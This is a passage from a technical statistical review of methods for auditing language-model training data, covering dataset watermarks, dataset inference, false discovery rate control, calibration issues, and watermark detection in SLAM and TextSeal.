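Developers can easily remove visible strings. Putting the random choice into the wording is less conspicuous. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) had a language model rephrase each document several times, using a different watermark key for each version. They published one version and kept the rest private. For each document, the test compares how well a suspect model predicts the public version with how well it predicts the private ones on average. A paired t-test then pools the differences across documents. The test detected four sets of evaluation questions that each made up less than 0.001% of a model's training text, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007.

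Every document shared the same few keys, which can raise the false-positive rate. A key can happen to favour words to which the model already gives a high probability, and this shifts the differences for the whole collection in the same direction. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) repeated the test with 1,000 random sets of keys on models that had not trained on the documents. For MMLU, the false-positive rate at a nominal 5% reached 15.8%. Rastogi and colleagues found no false alarms in twelve tests on unseen data, but if the true rate were 15.8% and the tests were independent, this would still happen about 13% of the time.

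The t-test counts a thousand documents as a thousand independent pieces of evidence, although the public key was chosen at random only once. With one public key and eight private ones, the public key has a one in nine chance of ranking first without any training, so the smallest p-value that the randomisation can justify is 0.11, however many documents there are. The solution is to choose the public version separately for each document, from versions with their own keys. Rastogi and colleagues allow for separate keys, which would tend to make the shifts cancel.

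The same approach makes Stouffer's method valid for hidden strings. Suppose a publisher splits 900 documents into ten groups of 90 and adds a different random string to each group. For any model that didn't train on the documents, each group's z-score depends only on its own seed, whatever the documents are about and whatever else the model has read. If the publisher compares each string with enough fresh ones, the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent because the seeds are. If training used all the documents and each string had an average score of 2, the expected Stouffer Z would be $2\sqrt{10}$, or about 6.3. Splitting the collection further would eventually weaken the test, because the model would see each string too few times to memorise it.

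These tests need the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which many companies don't provide. Huang and colleagues designed a test that uses only the model's answers. They randomly choose 250 secret pairs of common words and have another model edit the documents so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They later have the suspect model write 20,000 new exam questions and count how many secret pairs appear together unusually often compared with all other possible pairs. If 1% of all pairs appear together that often, we would expect 2.5 of the secret pairs to do so by chance. Finding 8 would give a p-value of about 0.004. The false-positive guarantee again comes from choosing the pairs at random, and it holds for any model that is independent of that choice.

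This test detected the edits in 58 of 60 training runs at the 5% level. All 60 runs were fine-tuning, in which an existing model trains further on a relatively small collection, so it is unclear how well the test would work on the trillions of tokens in a full training run. As with the hidden strings and the rephrased versions, the owner must also make the edits before publishing the documents.

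## Auditing collections of which only part was used in training

Few owners hide anything in their documents before publishing them, so most audits have to compare the suspect collection with other text the model hasn't seen. They also have to allow for partial use, because developers filter, sample and deduplicate the text they gather. An auditor may want to know whether the developer trained on any of the collection, or which documents it used.

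### Dataset inference

The best-known test for a whole collection is dataset inference, which Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) adapted to language models in *LLM Dataset Inference*. In their example, a writer who still has unpublished drafts of a book suspects that a company trained a model on the published version. Passages from the published book are the suspect set, and passages from the drafts are the validation set.

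1. The auditor divides each set into two halves, A and B.
2. For every passage in half A, the auditor calculates 52 membership scores, most of which measure in some way how well the model predicts the passage.
3. A linear regression on half A learns which combination of scores best separates suspect passages from validation passages.
4. The auditor applies this combination to up to 1,000 passages from each half B and compares the two averages with a one-sided t-test. A p-value below 0.1 counts as detection.

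The regression is necessary because no single score worked on all 20 parts of the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. By combining scores, the test detected training on all 20 parts, often with p-values around $10^{-30}$. For more than half of the parts, the test needed only about 100 passages.

When Maini and colleagues compared unseen text with unseen text, every p-value was above 0.5. This is less reassuring than it sounds, since an exact p-value would exceed 0.5 only half the time. The probable cause is the way they combine the results of ten random splits into halves:

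$$p = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1 - p_i)$$

Ten p-values of 0.07 combine to 0.52, and the result falls below 0.1 only if the ten average about 0.01 or less. The test is therefore much more conservative than its nominal 10% level. This protects somewhat against small errors in the null distribution but makes weak signals harder to detect.

Dataset inference requires access to the model's losses, a validation set that nobody else has seen, and suspect and validation passages from the same distribution. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because the regression can learn a difference in style as easily as a sign of training. This may have happened with MMLU and DROP.

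Zhao and colleagues proposed generating the missing validation set with a language model that learns to continue passages from the suspect collection. But when Zarzecki and colleagues tried this with 2,000 documents per collection, a classifier could easily tell the generated continuations from the real ones, and only 12 of 32 tests were correct. With a generator trained on nearly the full collections, 23 were correct.

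Dataset inference can also miss real training data. In the same study, it failed to detect the training questions of a medical exam set, MedQA-USMLE, in all seven medical models tested. Together, dataset inference and two other methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 checks.

Partial use makes misses more likely, because the t-test compares averages. With 1,000 passages on each side, a single split has 80% power if the suspect set averages about 0.095 standard deviations above the validation set. If training used only a tenth of the suspect passages, those passages would have to average 0.95 standard deviations above the validation set to produce the same overall difference.

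### Separate tests for documents and collections

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, use separate procedures to test a single document, test a whole collection, and identify a subset of the collection.

The audit first divides each document into chunks and calculates several membership scores per chunk. A logistic regression combines these scores into one number, after being trained on documents that the auditor knows were in or out of the training data, perhaps because the developer has disclosed this. Comparing each chunk's number with those of chunks from unseen documents gives a p-value. The Cauchy combination, which is dominated by the smallest p-values, then combines a document's chunk p-values into one score.

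The Cauchy combination suits long documents in which only a few passages carry a signal. If one of eight chunks has a p-value of 0.001 and the other seven have 0.5, Stouffer's method gives a pooled p-value of 0.14, while the Cauchy combination gives 0.008. On scientific papers, the Cauchy score ranked a member (a paper used in training) above a non-member about as often as a plain average of the chunk scores did (75.5% against 76.0% of the time). But at a threshold that 1% of non-members exceeded, the Cauchy score identified 15.6% of members and the average identified 7.4%. The result at this strict threshold matters more to anyone who intends to name specific documents as training data.

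Chunks from the same paper aren't independent, so the auditor calculates p-values from ranks rather than from the Cauchy score's theoretical distribution. The auditor ranks each suspect document among $n_{\text{cal}}$ calibration documents, which are similar documents that the model hasn't seen, as for a watermark key among decoys. The resulting p-value is valid if an unseen suspect is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

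For the collection as a whole, Niu and colleagues compare the distribution of the suspects' scores with that of the calibration scores. After converting the scores to values between 0 and 1, they calculate the energy distance

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathrm{E}|U - V| - \mathrm{E}|U - U'| - \mathrm{E}|V - V'|$$

where $U$ and $U'$ are the scores of two randomly chosen suspects, and $V$ and $V'$ those of two randomly chosen calibration documents. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. To get a p-value, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels "suspect" and "calibration" among the documents and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

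The energy test can detect a change in spread or shape that leaves the average unchanged, which a t-test would miss. But it doesn't show which group's scores are higher, so it could also reject a clean collection that the model predicted unusually badly. The auditor should therefore check that the suspects' scores are higher.

### Accusing everyone after a pooled rejection

Suppose a school tests 100 essays for a watermark. Twenty of them carry it, with scores that average 2, and the other eighty have standard normal scores. The expected Stouffer Z is $0.2 \times 2 \times \sqrt{100} = 4$, so the pooled test rejects the global null about 99% of the time. That rejection is correct, but if the school then accuses all 100 students, 80 of the accusations are false.

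More evidence, such as longer essays, wouldn't solve this. It would raise the carriers' scores and lower the pooled p-value, but the same 80 students would still be innocent.

The school might instead accuse only the students whose own p-values are at most 0.05. This would catch about 13 of the 20 carriers and 4 of the 80 innocent students, so about a quarter of the accusations would be wrong. This fraction depends heavily on the strength of the signal. If the carriers' scores averaged 1 instead of 2, the school would catch only about 5 of them and still accuse 4 innocent students.

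### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected fraction of wrong names. The auditor chooses a limit $q$, such as 10%, and sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. The next step is to find the largest rank $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\,q$$

The auditor then names the $r$ documents with the smallest p-values. Here is an example with ten documents and $q = 0.10$.

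| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.02 | no |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 to 10 | 0.210 or more | 0.06 to 0.10 | no |

The largest rank that passes is 4, so the procedure selects the first four documents. This includes the second document, even though its p-value is above the limit for its rank, because the rule uses only the largest rank that passes. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would require a p-value of at most 0.01 and select only the first document.

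The limits follow from a simple count. At a threshold $t$, at most $mt$ unseen documents fall below it by chance on average. If the auditor names $r$ documents at the threshold $t = rq/m$, that comes to $rq$ wrong names out of $r$, or a fraction $q$. (This isn't a full proof, because the data determine $r$.)

The guarantee applies to the average over many audits, so the fraction of wrong names in a single audit can be higher than 10%. It is 25% if one of the four names in the example is wrong. In a clean collection every name is wrong, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of naming anyone, which the procedure keeps at or below 10%.

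Applied to the 100 essays, the rules compare roughly as follows.

| Rule | Carriers accused | Innocent students accused | Wrong accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if the pool is significant | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Every p-value of at most 0.05 | 13 | 4 | 24% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 6 or 7 | 0.6 | 8% |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 2 | 0.04 | 2% |

Even 8% may be far too many for students, but a list with a known error rate could be useful in a copyright case. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites a lawsuit in which the film company Strike 3 alleges that Meta infringed at least 2,396 of its films. The potential damages exceed $350 million, or roughly $150,000 per film. If an auditor listed that many films at a false discovery rate of 10%, about 240 could be listed by mistake.

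An auditor also needs enough calibration documents to be able to name just one suspect document. With 100 suspects and $q = 0.10$, naming just one requires a p-value of at most 0.001, and so at least 999 calibration documents. With only 99, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so the auditor can name either no documents or at least ten.

### Detecting a collection and naming its members

Niu and colleagues tested collections of 30, 50 and 100 documents, with between 10% and 100% of each collection used in training. They drew 1,000 random collections for each combination of size and share. They ran the energy test at the 5% level and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at $q = 0.10$.

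The documents came from three sources. The first was arXiv papers from the Pile, on which Pythia-6.9B was trained from scratch. The second was Cosmopedia, a set of synthetic explanatory texts. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 of these texts for ten passes. The third was HealthCareMagic, from which they used 89,732 medical questions and answers to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and they tested the model after the second pass. The ranges in the table cover the different collection sizes.

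| Source | Members caught at 1% false positives | Collections rejected, half used | Members named, half used |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 15.6% | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
| Cosmopedia | 15.2% | 96.7% to 100% | under a third |
| HealthCareMagic | 53.5% | 100% | about 75% |

For arXiv, when training had used half the papers in a 100-paper collection, the test rejected the null hypothesis for essentially every such collection, but the auditor could identify fewer than one in ten of the papers used. Even when training had used every paper, the procedure identified only 11% to 13% of them. The measured false discovery rate stayed below 10% for all three sources in these main experiments.

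The accuracy on single papers explains most of the gap. If training used 50 of 100 papers, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 8 of the members and, on average, 0.5 non-members, so about 6% of the flagged papers are non-members. At a 5% false-positive rate, 23% of members pass the threshold. That adds about four members and two non-members, and raises the share of non-members to 18%. An auditor who wants to keep that share below 10% therefore can't identify many more than 8 members. The procedure did somewhat worse because it has to find its threshold from the data and sometimes flags no papers.

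The gap isn't inevitable. With the medical records, a member scored higher than a non-member 97% of the time, and the procedure identified over 90% of members when training had used most of the collection. Niu and colleagues suggest that repeated training on the same documents leaves a stronger trace. That could explain why both fine-tuned models were easier to audit than the one trained from scratch. It doesn't explain why two passes over the medical records left a clearer trace than ten over Cosmopedia, so the type of text, the model or the training method probably matters too.

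Small shares were hard to detect even at the collection level. When a tenth of a Cosmopedia collection had been used in training, the energy test rejected only 9.1% to 26.2% of the time. Stouffer's method might have done better. Members scored higher than non-members 84.8% of the time, which corresponds to an average z-score of about 1.45 for members if the scores are normal. With plenty of calibration documents, Stouffer's method would then reject about 43% of the 100-document collections. The energy test loses some power here because it tests for any kind of difference, while training mostly raises the scores.

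An auditor who can identify only a few of the documents that carry a signal may still be able to put a lower bound on their number. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, test every possible group of documents, using computational shortcuts. The largest group that the test fails to reject might be entirely clean, so the lower bound is the number of documents outside it.

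### Calibration documents that don't match

The guarantees for all three procedures assume that unseen suspects and calibration documents are interchangeable. Niu and colleagues checked this on the medical records by changing the calibration set. For collections of 30 records, using 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 calibration records made little difference. The mix of records mattered more. When the calibration set contained too many long answers, the procedure flagged more members and more non-members, and the false discovery rate exceeded 10% in collections where a tenth of the records had been used in training.

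A likely reason is that the score of a long answer averages over more tokens, so it varies less. A short answer that the model has never seen can then look unusual beside mostly long ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate below $q$ times the share of non-members, which is 9% when training used a tenth of the collection and 5% when it used half. The error showed up when training used the smallest share of the collection because this bound is then closest to $q$.

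Niu and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect matches. If the joint distribution of all the scores differs from an interchangeable one by at most $\delta$ in the probability of any event, then the false discovery rate rises by at most $\delta$. The bound is hard to use in practice because $\delta$ covers all the documents together. Suppose 100 unseen suspects score only 0.1 standard deviations higher than the calibration documents. The difference from an exact match is then $\delta = 0.38$, which raises the guaranteed limit on the false discovery rate from 10% to 48%.

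Liu and colleagues use the slack in the procedure to name more documents. They estimate the share $\hat\pi$ of members in the collection and multiply every p-value by $1 - \hat\pi$ before applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. In one test on Wikipedia passages with a 10% limit, this raised the proportion of members named from 0.46% to 1.65%. In another test with a 50% limit, where half of the names may be wrong, the proportion rose from 52% to 86%.

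Liu and colleagues' method controlled errors better than an earlier one from *A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). With a 5% limit on the Wikipedia passages, Liu and colleagues measured an error rate of 4.9% for their own method and 13.1% for the earlier one.

But the Wikipedia test is easier than a real audit. Its members are older passages, and its non-members, including those used for calibration, are newer. In a real audit, suspect documents that were not used in training would usually be old too. If the calibration documents all date from after the model's training, as Liu and colleagues suggest they could, even these unused documents may score differently from them because of their age. Maini and colleagues compared older and newer Wikipedia passages, none of which the model had trained on, and found that a common membership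 score still ranked the older passages higher about 70% of the time.

### One calibration sample for the whole pool

Even a perfectly matched calibration sample can cause false positives if an auditor uses it for every suspect and then pools the scores with Stouffer's method. Suppose that unseen documents have scores with mean $\mu_0$ and a known standard deviation $\sigma$. The auditor doesn't know $\mu_0$, so the z-scores use the average $\bar{x}_{\text{cal}}$ of the calibration documents instead:

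$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}_{\text{cal}}}{\sigma}$$

For $m$ suspects, the Stouffer Z is then

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{x_i - \mu_0}{\sigma} \;-\; \sqrt{m}\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{cal}} - \mu_0}{\sigma}$$

The first term is the ordinary Stouffer Z, with variance 1. The second is the error in the calibration average, which every suspect shares. An average of $n_{\text{cal}}$ scores has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{cal}}$, so the second term has variance $m/n_{\text{cal}}$. The two terms are independent, which gives

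$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = 1 + \frac{m}{n_{\text{cal}}}$$

With 100 suspects and 100 calibration documents, the pooled z-score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of $1 - \Phi(1.645/1.41)$, or about 12%. The table gives the rates for other sample sizes.

| Calibration documents for 100 suspects | False-positive rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
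| 1,000 | 6% |
| 200 | 9% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 33 | 21% |
| 10 | 31% |

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives the same inflation for p-values based on ranks. When two unseen suspects are ranked against the same calibration documents, their p-values have a correlation of $1/(n_{\text{cal}} + 2)$. The inflation occurs with Fisher's method and a broad class of other sums. It should also occur with Stouffer's method if the auditor first deals with p-values of exactly 1, which occur whenever a suspect scores below every calibration document.

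The simplest correction is to divide $Z$ by $\sqrt{1 + m/n_{\text{cal}}}$. The two-sample t-test in dataset inference, the shuffling in the energy test and the Mann-Whitney test already account for the randomness of the comparison sample. Magnani and colleagues show that the Mann-Whitney test, a standard comparison of ranks, is equivalent to adding the rank-based p-values. All of these methods lose power when the calibration sample is small. A pool with an expected $Z$ of 2.5 has 80% power if the null mean is known exactly, but only 55% after the correction if there are as many calibration documents as suspect documents.

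The correction makes the false-positive rate right on average over the calibration samples an auditor might draw. An auditor who draws an unlucky sample will still get too many false alarms whenever they use it. With equal numbers of suspect and calibration documents, one auditor in ten draws a sample that gives the uncorrected 5% test a false-positive rate of 36% or more. With the correction, that figure is still about 15%.

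The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less affected by a shared calibration sample. Bates and colleagues proved that it still keeps the false discovery rate below $q$ on average over calibration samples, because the p-values are positively dependent. Niu and colleagues used one calibration set throughout each main experiment, so their results don't show how much the error rate varies between calibration sets.

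Auditors who need a guarantee for their own sample can use an adjustment from Bates and colleagues, which increases the p-values enough to make them valid for, say, 90% of calibration samples. With 1,000 calibration documents, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. Bates and colleagues tested the adjustment on records of credit card fraud with a 20% limit on false discoveries. With the original p-values, the worst tenth of samples had false discovery rates of at least 22.8%, and the adjustment lowered this to 20.2%. The average proportion of fraud cases found fell from 68% to 61%. In a mammography dataset with a weaker signal, the proportion found fell from 18% to 6%.

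## Pooling only the strongest scores: SLAM and TextSeal

Scores from contributors without a signal dilute a Stouffer sum. Dropping the low scores reduces this dilution, because most of them come from such contributors. But some contributors without a signal score high by chance, and their scores stay in the pool. The remaining scores then average well above zero even when no contributor carries a signal, so their pooled value no longer follows the standard normal distribution.

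### What a cut-off does to the null

Suppose an analyst keeps only scores of at least $c$. If the scores are independent standard normal variables, a share $1 - \Phi(c)$ of them survives, and the survivors have mean

$$\mathrm{E}[z \mid z \ge c] = \frac{\phi(c)}{1 - \Phi(c)}$$

where $\phi(c)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $c$. With a cut-off of 0.5, about 31% of the scores survive, with a mean of 1.14. If the analyst starts with $n$ scores and applies Stouffer's formula to the survivors, the result is roughly

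$$\mathrm{E}[Z] \approx \frac{0.31n \times 1.14}{\sqrt{0.31n}} \approx 0.63\sqrt{n}$$

That is about 2 for ten scores and 6.3 for a hundred, even though none carries a signal. A test that rejects above 1.645 would raise a false alarm about two thirds of the time with ten scores and almost always with a hundred. Dividing by the square root of the original number of scores doesn't fix this, because the expected value for a hundred scores would still be 3.5.

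The cut-off is legitimate if the analyst also changes the null distribution. With a hundred signal-free scores, the pooled value has a mean of 6.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a 5% test should reject above roughly 7.5. The next table gives this corrected test's power for the three signals used earlier to compare Stouffer's method with the alternatives. The last column uses a normal approximation.

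| Signal in 100 documents | All scores | Only scores of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in every document | 91% | 74% |
| 2 in ten documents | 64% | 91% |
| 5 in one document | 13% | 28% |

Dropping low scores helps when a minority of documents carry a fairly strong signal, and in that case it does about as well as Fisher's method. It hurts when every document carries a weak signal, because many of the discarded scores then contain evidence. The analyst has to fix the cut-off in advance, since trying several and keeping the most favourable one would change the null distribution again.

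### SLAM's seven features

In *SLAM*, Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) use a cut-off of 0.5 to detect a watermark within a single text. Their watermark changes grammar instead of favouring particular words. They collected 46,579 pairs of sentences that differ in one construction, such as active and passive voice, and found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to these constructions. They push the model's activity along some of these directions as it writes, which makes it use certain constructions more often. The contributors are grammatical features, and a secret key selects seven of them for each document.

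To test a text, the detector runs it through the model and measures the average activity along each of the seven directions. It subtracts the average for unmarked text and divides by a standard error, which gives a score $z_j$ for each feature. It then drops every score below 0.5 and pools the set $A$ of remaining scores:

$$z_{\text{raw}} = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} z_j}{\sqrt{|A|}}, \qquad A = \{j : z_j \ge 0.5\}$$

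If the seven scores were independent standard normal variables on unmarked text, the raw score would average about 1.6. Harel-Canada and Sahai therefore calculate raw scores for a sample of unmarked texts, take their mean and standard deviation, and rescale:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z_{\text{raw}} - \mu_{\text{raw}}}{\sigma_{\text{raw}}}$$

The detector flags a text if $\hat{z}$ is at least 2. A standard normal variable exceeds 2 about 2.3% of the time, and a direct calculation with seven independent normal scores gives a false-positive rate of about 2.2%, so the second step accounts for the cut-off well.

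Rescaling also corrects much of an error in the individual scores. Their standard errors treat the tokens of a text as independent, but neighbouring tokens often belong to the same construction. The correction is only reliable for texts about as long as those in the sample, which had at most 200 new tokens. Much longer unmarked texts could pass the threshold too often because their standard errors would be too small, as in the OLMo 2 experiment.

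### What a hundred unmarked texts can certify

The sample consisted of 100 texts that the unmarked model had written from the same prompts as the evaluation. Even if raw scores are exactly normal, 100 texts don't determine their mean and standard deviation precisely. The nominal false-positive rate at $\hat{z} = 2$ is 2.3%, but the true rate would be between 1.5% and 3.4% in about two thirds of such samples.

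Harel-Canada and Sahai also counted how many unmarked texts passed the threshold and found a rate consistent with 2.3%. But they had used the same 100 texts to set the threshold, so the check can't show how the detector behaves on other text. The check is also weak because only two or three of the 100 texts should pass. If two did, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 0.2% to 7%.

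The sample is even less informative about very high scores. Watermarked texts from two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model had average calibrated scores of 14.9 and 11.8. Under a normal distribution, a score of 14.9 has a p-value of about $10^{-50}$. But if none of 100 unmarked texts scores that high, this shows only that fewer than about 3% of such texts do. Any stronger claim assumes that the normal curve fits the far tail. With seven independent normal scores, false positives at $\hat{z} = 4$ are already roughly one and a half times as common as the normal curve predicts.

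These limits cast little doubt on SLAM's ability to detect unedited output. The detector flagged all 100 watermarked texts from each model, both before and after the researchers deleted or replaced words, though a program that paraphrases whole passages cut the detection rate to 12% and 10%. The generator helps the detector by writing up to four versions of each text and returning the first that passes. If a single version passed 70% of the time, four independent tries would succeed 99% of the time. These retries can't cause false positives on human writing, because people don't use the detector to choose which version to publish.

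These experiments don't show how often the detector flags human writing, because the unmarked texts all came from Gemma. A laboratory report full of passive sentences might score high even without a watermark. In a green-list watermark, the random choice of key protects against this. SLAM's key protects much less because in these experiments it consisted of seven features from a pool of ten, so any two documents had at least four features in common.

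This matters most when pooling SLAM scores from many documents, because any error from an author's style would accumulate, and so would the error from calibrating every document against the same 100 texts.

### Finding the watermarked stretch

A detector can keep the original null distribution for each test and adjust for the number of tests it runs, instead of estimating a new null distribution. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to find watermarked passages in long documents, such as a few generated paragraphs pasted into a report. Its watermark is a version of Gumbel-max that switches between two secret keys, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

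Suppose a document has $n$ tokens and a share $\rho$ of them carry the watermark. (Here $\rho$ is a share, not a correlation.) Each watermarked token raises the expected score by $\delta$ standard deviations. By the earlier formula for a mixed pool, a test of the whole document has an expected $Z$ of $\rho\delta\sqrt{n}$. A test of exactly the right stretch divides the same total signal, $\rho n \delta$, by the square root of that stretch's length:

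$$\mathrm{E}[Z_{\text{stretch}}] = \frac{\rho n \delta}{\sqrt{\rho n}} = \delta\sqrt{\rho n}$$

The expected $Z$ of the watermarked stretch is larger than that of the whole document by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. For example, if a document of 8,000 tokens contains a watermarked stretch of 400 tokens with $\delta = 0.3$, the whole document has an expected $Z$ of 1.3, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The stretch alone has an expected $Z$ of 6, which corresponds to a p-value of about one in a billion.

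The detector doesn't know where the stretch is, and an unmarked document of 8,000 tokens contains about 32 million possible stretches, some of which will score high by chance. TextSeal tries only a small selection. By default it starts with windows of 64 tokens, moves them along by half their length each time, and then doubles the length and repeats. There are about $2n/L$ windows of length $L$, so the total is about

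$$M \approx \frac{2n}{64}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots\right) \approx \frac{4n}{64}$$

which is 500 for this document. (The exact number is 486, because the windows have to fit.) The detector multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows, as in a Bonferroni correction. It multiplies by another 3 because it also tests the whole document and combinations of several windows, and reports the best of the three results.

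For a 5% test, one window then needs a z-score of about 4.0. Trying every possible stretch would raise the required score only to about 6.1, so Sander and colleagues overstate the penalty when they call it "insurmountable". Testing only the selected windows still works better in this example. At least one 256-token window always lies entirely within the watermarked stretch, with an expected score of 4.8, so the search detects the watermark at least 79% of the time. Trying every stretch would detect it about half the time, and a single test of the whole document 38% of the time.

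A rough rule shows when a search is worthwhile. For large scores, the p-value is approximately $e^{-Z^2/2}$, so one window in the right place beats the whole document if

$$\frac{\delta^2 n\,\rho(1-\rho)}{2} > \ln M$$

In the example, the left side is 17 and the right side is 6.2. If nearly the whole document carries the watermark, $1-\rho$ is close to zero and leaving anything out gains little. If the watermarked stretch is very short, it contains too little evidence to make up for the search.

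### Watermarked answers in Wikipedia articles

Sander and colleagues tested this by inserting 400-token watermarked answers into unmarked Wikipedia text. When they kept each answer whole and lengthened the surrounding document, the ordinary whole-document test stopped reaching a p-value of 0.01 once the document was about 4,000 tokens long. The search still gave p-values below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, when the watermark covered 3.3% of the document.

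They then split the 400 tokens into equal pieces and scattered them through a document of 8,000. The whole-document test gave a p-value of about 0.1 however they split the tokens, since a sum doesn't depend on where its terms are. The search detected the watermark with up to three pieces but was much weaker with five.

The penalty for combining windows explains much of this. When the detector pools several windows, it has to correct for every set it could have chosen and for having tried up to five windows at once. The table shows the pooled z-score it needs at the 1% level in an 8,000-token document.

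| Windows combined | Possible choices | z-score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 486 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 19 million | 6.5 |
| 5 | 221 billion | 7.8 |

Splitting the answer adds no evidence, so the same 400 tokens have to pass a much higher threshold. The windows also fit short pieces less well, which loses some of the signal.

The correction guarantees the false-positive rate only if the p-values for single windows are accurate at very small values, about 7 in a million for a z-score of 4.3 and about 4 in 100 billion for 6.5. Sander and colleagues ran the detector without the search on a million human-written passages of 256 tokens, and the false-positive rates were close to the theory down to about 1 in 10,000. The simplest form of Gumbel-max has an exact theoretical distribution, so trusting it at smaller p-values seems reasonable. But TextSeal's default test, which gives more weight to tokens where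 the model had more choice, uses an approximate distribution with the right mean and variance. Running the complete search on thousands of long human-written documents and counting the alarms would check the false-positive rate directly.

After a detection, TextSeal marks the tokens that appear to carry the watermark. It finds them with a moving average of the scores and drops the penalty for searching, which would make it miss short fragments. The document's false-positive rate therefore doesn't apply to the marked sentences. Someone who accuses a writer over one marked sentence makes the same mistake as the school that accused every student after a pooled rejection. A detector can avoid the search penalty and still control its false-positive rate if it uses one part of the evidence to search and the rest to test.

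### Studies in the file drawer

Selection can also happen before pooling. If researchers publish mainly significant results, most published z-scores have already passed a cut-off, and pooling them with Stouffer's method may show an effect that doesn't exist. Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, described the extreme case, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that are significant by chance and the other 95% stay in file drawers.

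Rosenthal's response was to calculate how many unpublished studies it would take to cancel a published result. Suppose $k$ published studies have z-scores that add up to $S$, and $N$ unpublished studies have scores that average zero. Adding the unpublished studies leaves the sum unchanged but raises the denominator to $\sqrt{k + N}$. The pooled score falls to the 5% threshold when

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{k + N}} = 1.645, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{S^2}{1.645^2} - k$$

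For the 25 scores of 0.5 from the first section, $S = 12.5$ and $N$ is about 33. Rosenthal suggested treating a result as safe if $N$ exceeds $5k + 10$, which is 135 here, so this result would not qualify. $N$ can be much larger for larger collections. In two of Rosenthal's examples, canceling 94 published studies would take over 3,200 unpublished ones, and canceling 311 would take nearly 50,000.

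Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, report that this "fail-safe number" was still the second most common check for publication bias in reviews of psychology and ecology. They also point out that it concerns only significance, not how large the effect would be with the missing studies included.

The main objection is that if journals take the high scores and there is no effect, the unpublished scores must average less than zero, not zero. Scargle (1999) illustrates this in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* with 1,000 studies of an effect that doesn't exist. The 50 studies with z-scores above 1.645 get published. They average 2.06, by the formula for scores above a cut-off, so their Stouffer Z is 14.6 and the p-value is about $10^{-48}$. Rosenthal's formula gives nearly 3,900 as the number of unpublished studies needed to cancel this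 result, far above the 260 required by the rule of thumb. The true number of unpublished studies is 950, and their scores average −0.11, which brings the expected total to zero.

Fragkos and colleagues describe a correction by Iyengar and Greenhouse, which replaces the assumed average of zero with the average of a normal variable below the cut-off:

$$\frac{S - 0.1085\,N}{\sqrt{k + N}} = 1.645$$

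In Scargle's example this gives about 570 studies instead of nearly 3,900.

Scargle goes too far in arguing that even a small file drawer usually causes a large bias, so that pooled results are trustworthy only if practically no studies are missing. The argument relies on a formula for the average published score when journals publish all significant studies and a share of the others. The formula divides by the number of significant studies, but it should divide by the number published. If journals publish half of the non-significant studies, the formula gives an average of 1.03, but the correct average is 0.098.

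The effect of such a small bias grows with the size of the pool. If researchers carry out 20 studies of a nonexistent effect and journals publish all the significant ones and half of the rest, a nominal 5% Stouffer test on the published studies has a false-positive rate of about 11%. With 1,000 studies, the rate is about 71%.

A meta-analyst who knew exactly how journals select studies could calculate the correct null distribution, as an analyst can for a cut-off of 0.5. Scargle thinks the selection rule can't be known, because it depends on many decisions by researchers, referees and editors, and recommends registering studies before their results are known. Auditors of language models could do the same by listing every collection, model and score they intend to test before running the first test.

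## FissionGuard and the test for more than a set share

A school that allows students some help from a language model may need to know whether more than a quarter of an essay is watermarked. Rejecting the global null shows only that some of the essay is watermarked.

### Removing the highest scores

To claim that more than a share $\eta$ of $n$ contributors carry the signal, the analyst has to reject the partial-conjunction null that at most $b = \lfloor \eta n \rfloor$ of them do. Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller proposed the standard test in 2008. The analyst ignores the $b$ smallest p-values and pools the others by an ordinary rule. With Stouffer's rule this means removing the $b$ highest z-scores. If $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(n)}$ are the sorted scores, the statistic is

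$$Z_b = \frac{z_{(1)} + z_{(2)} + \dots + z_{(n-b)}}{\sqrt{n-b}}$$

and the test at the 5% level rejects if it exceeds 1.645.

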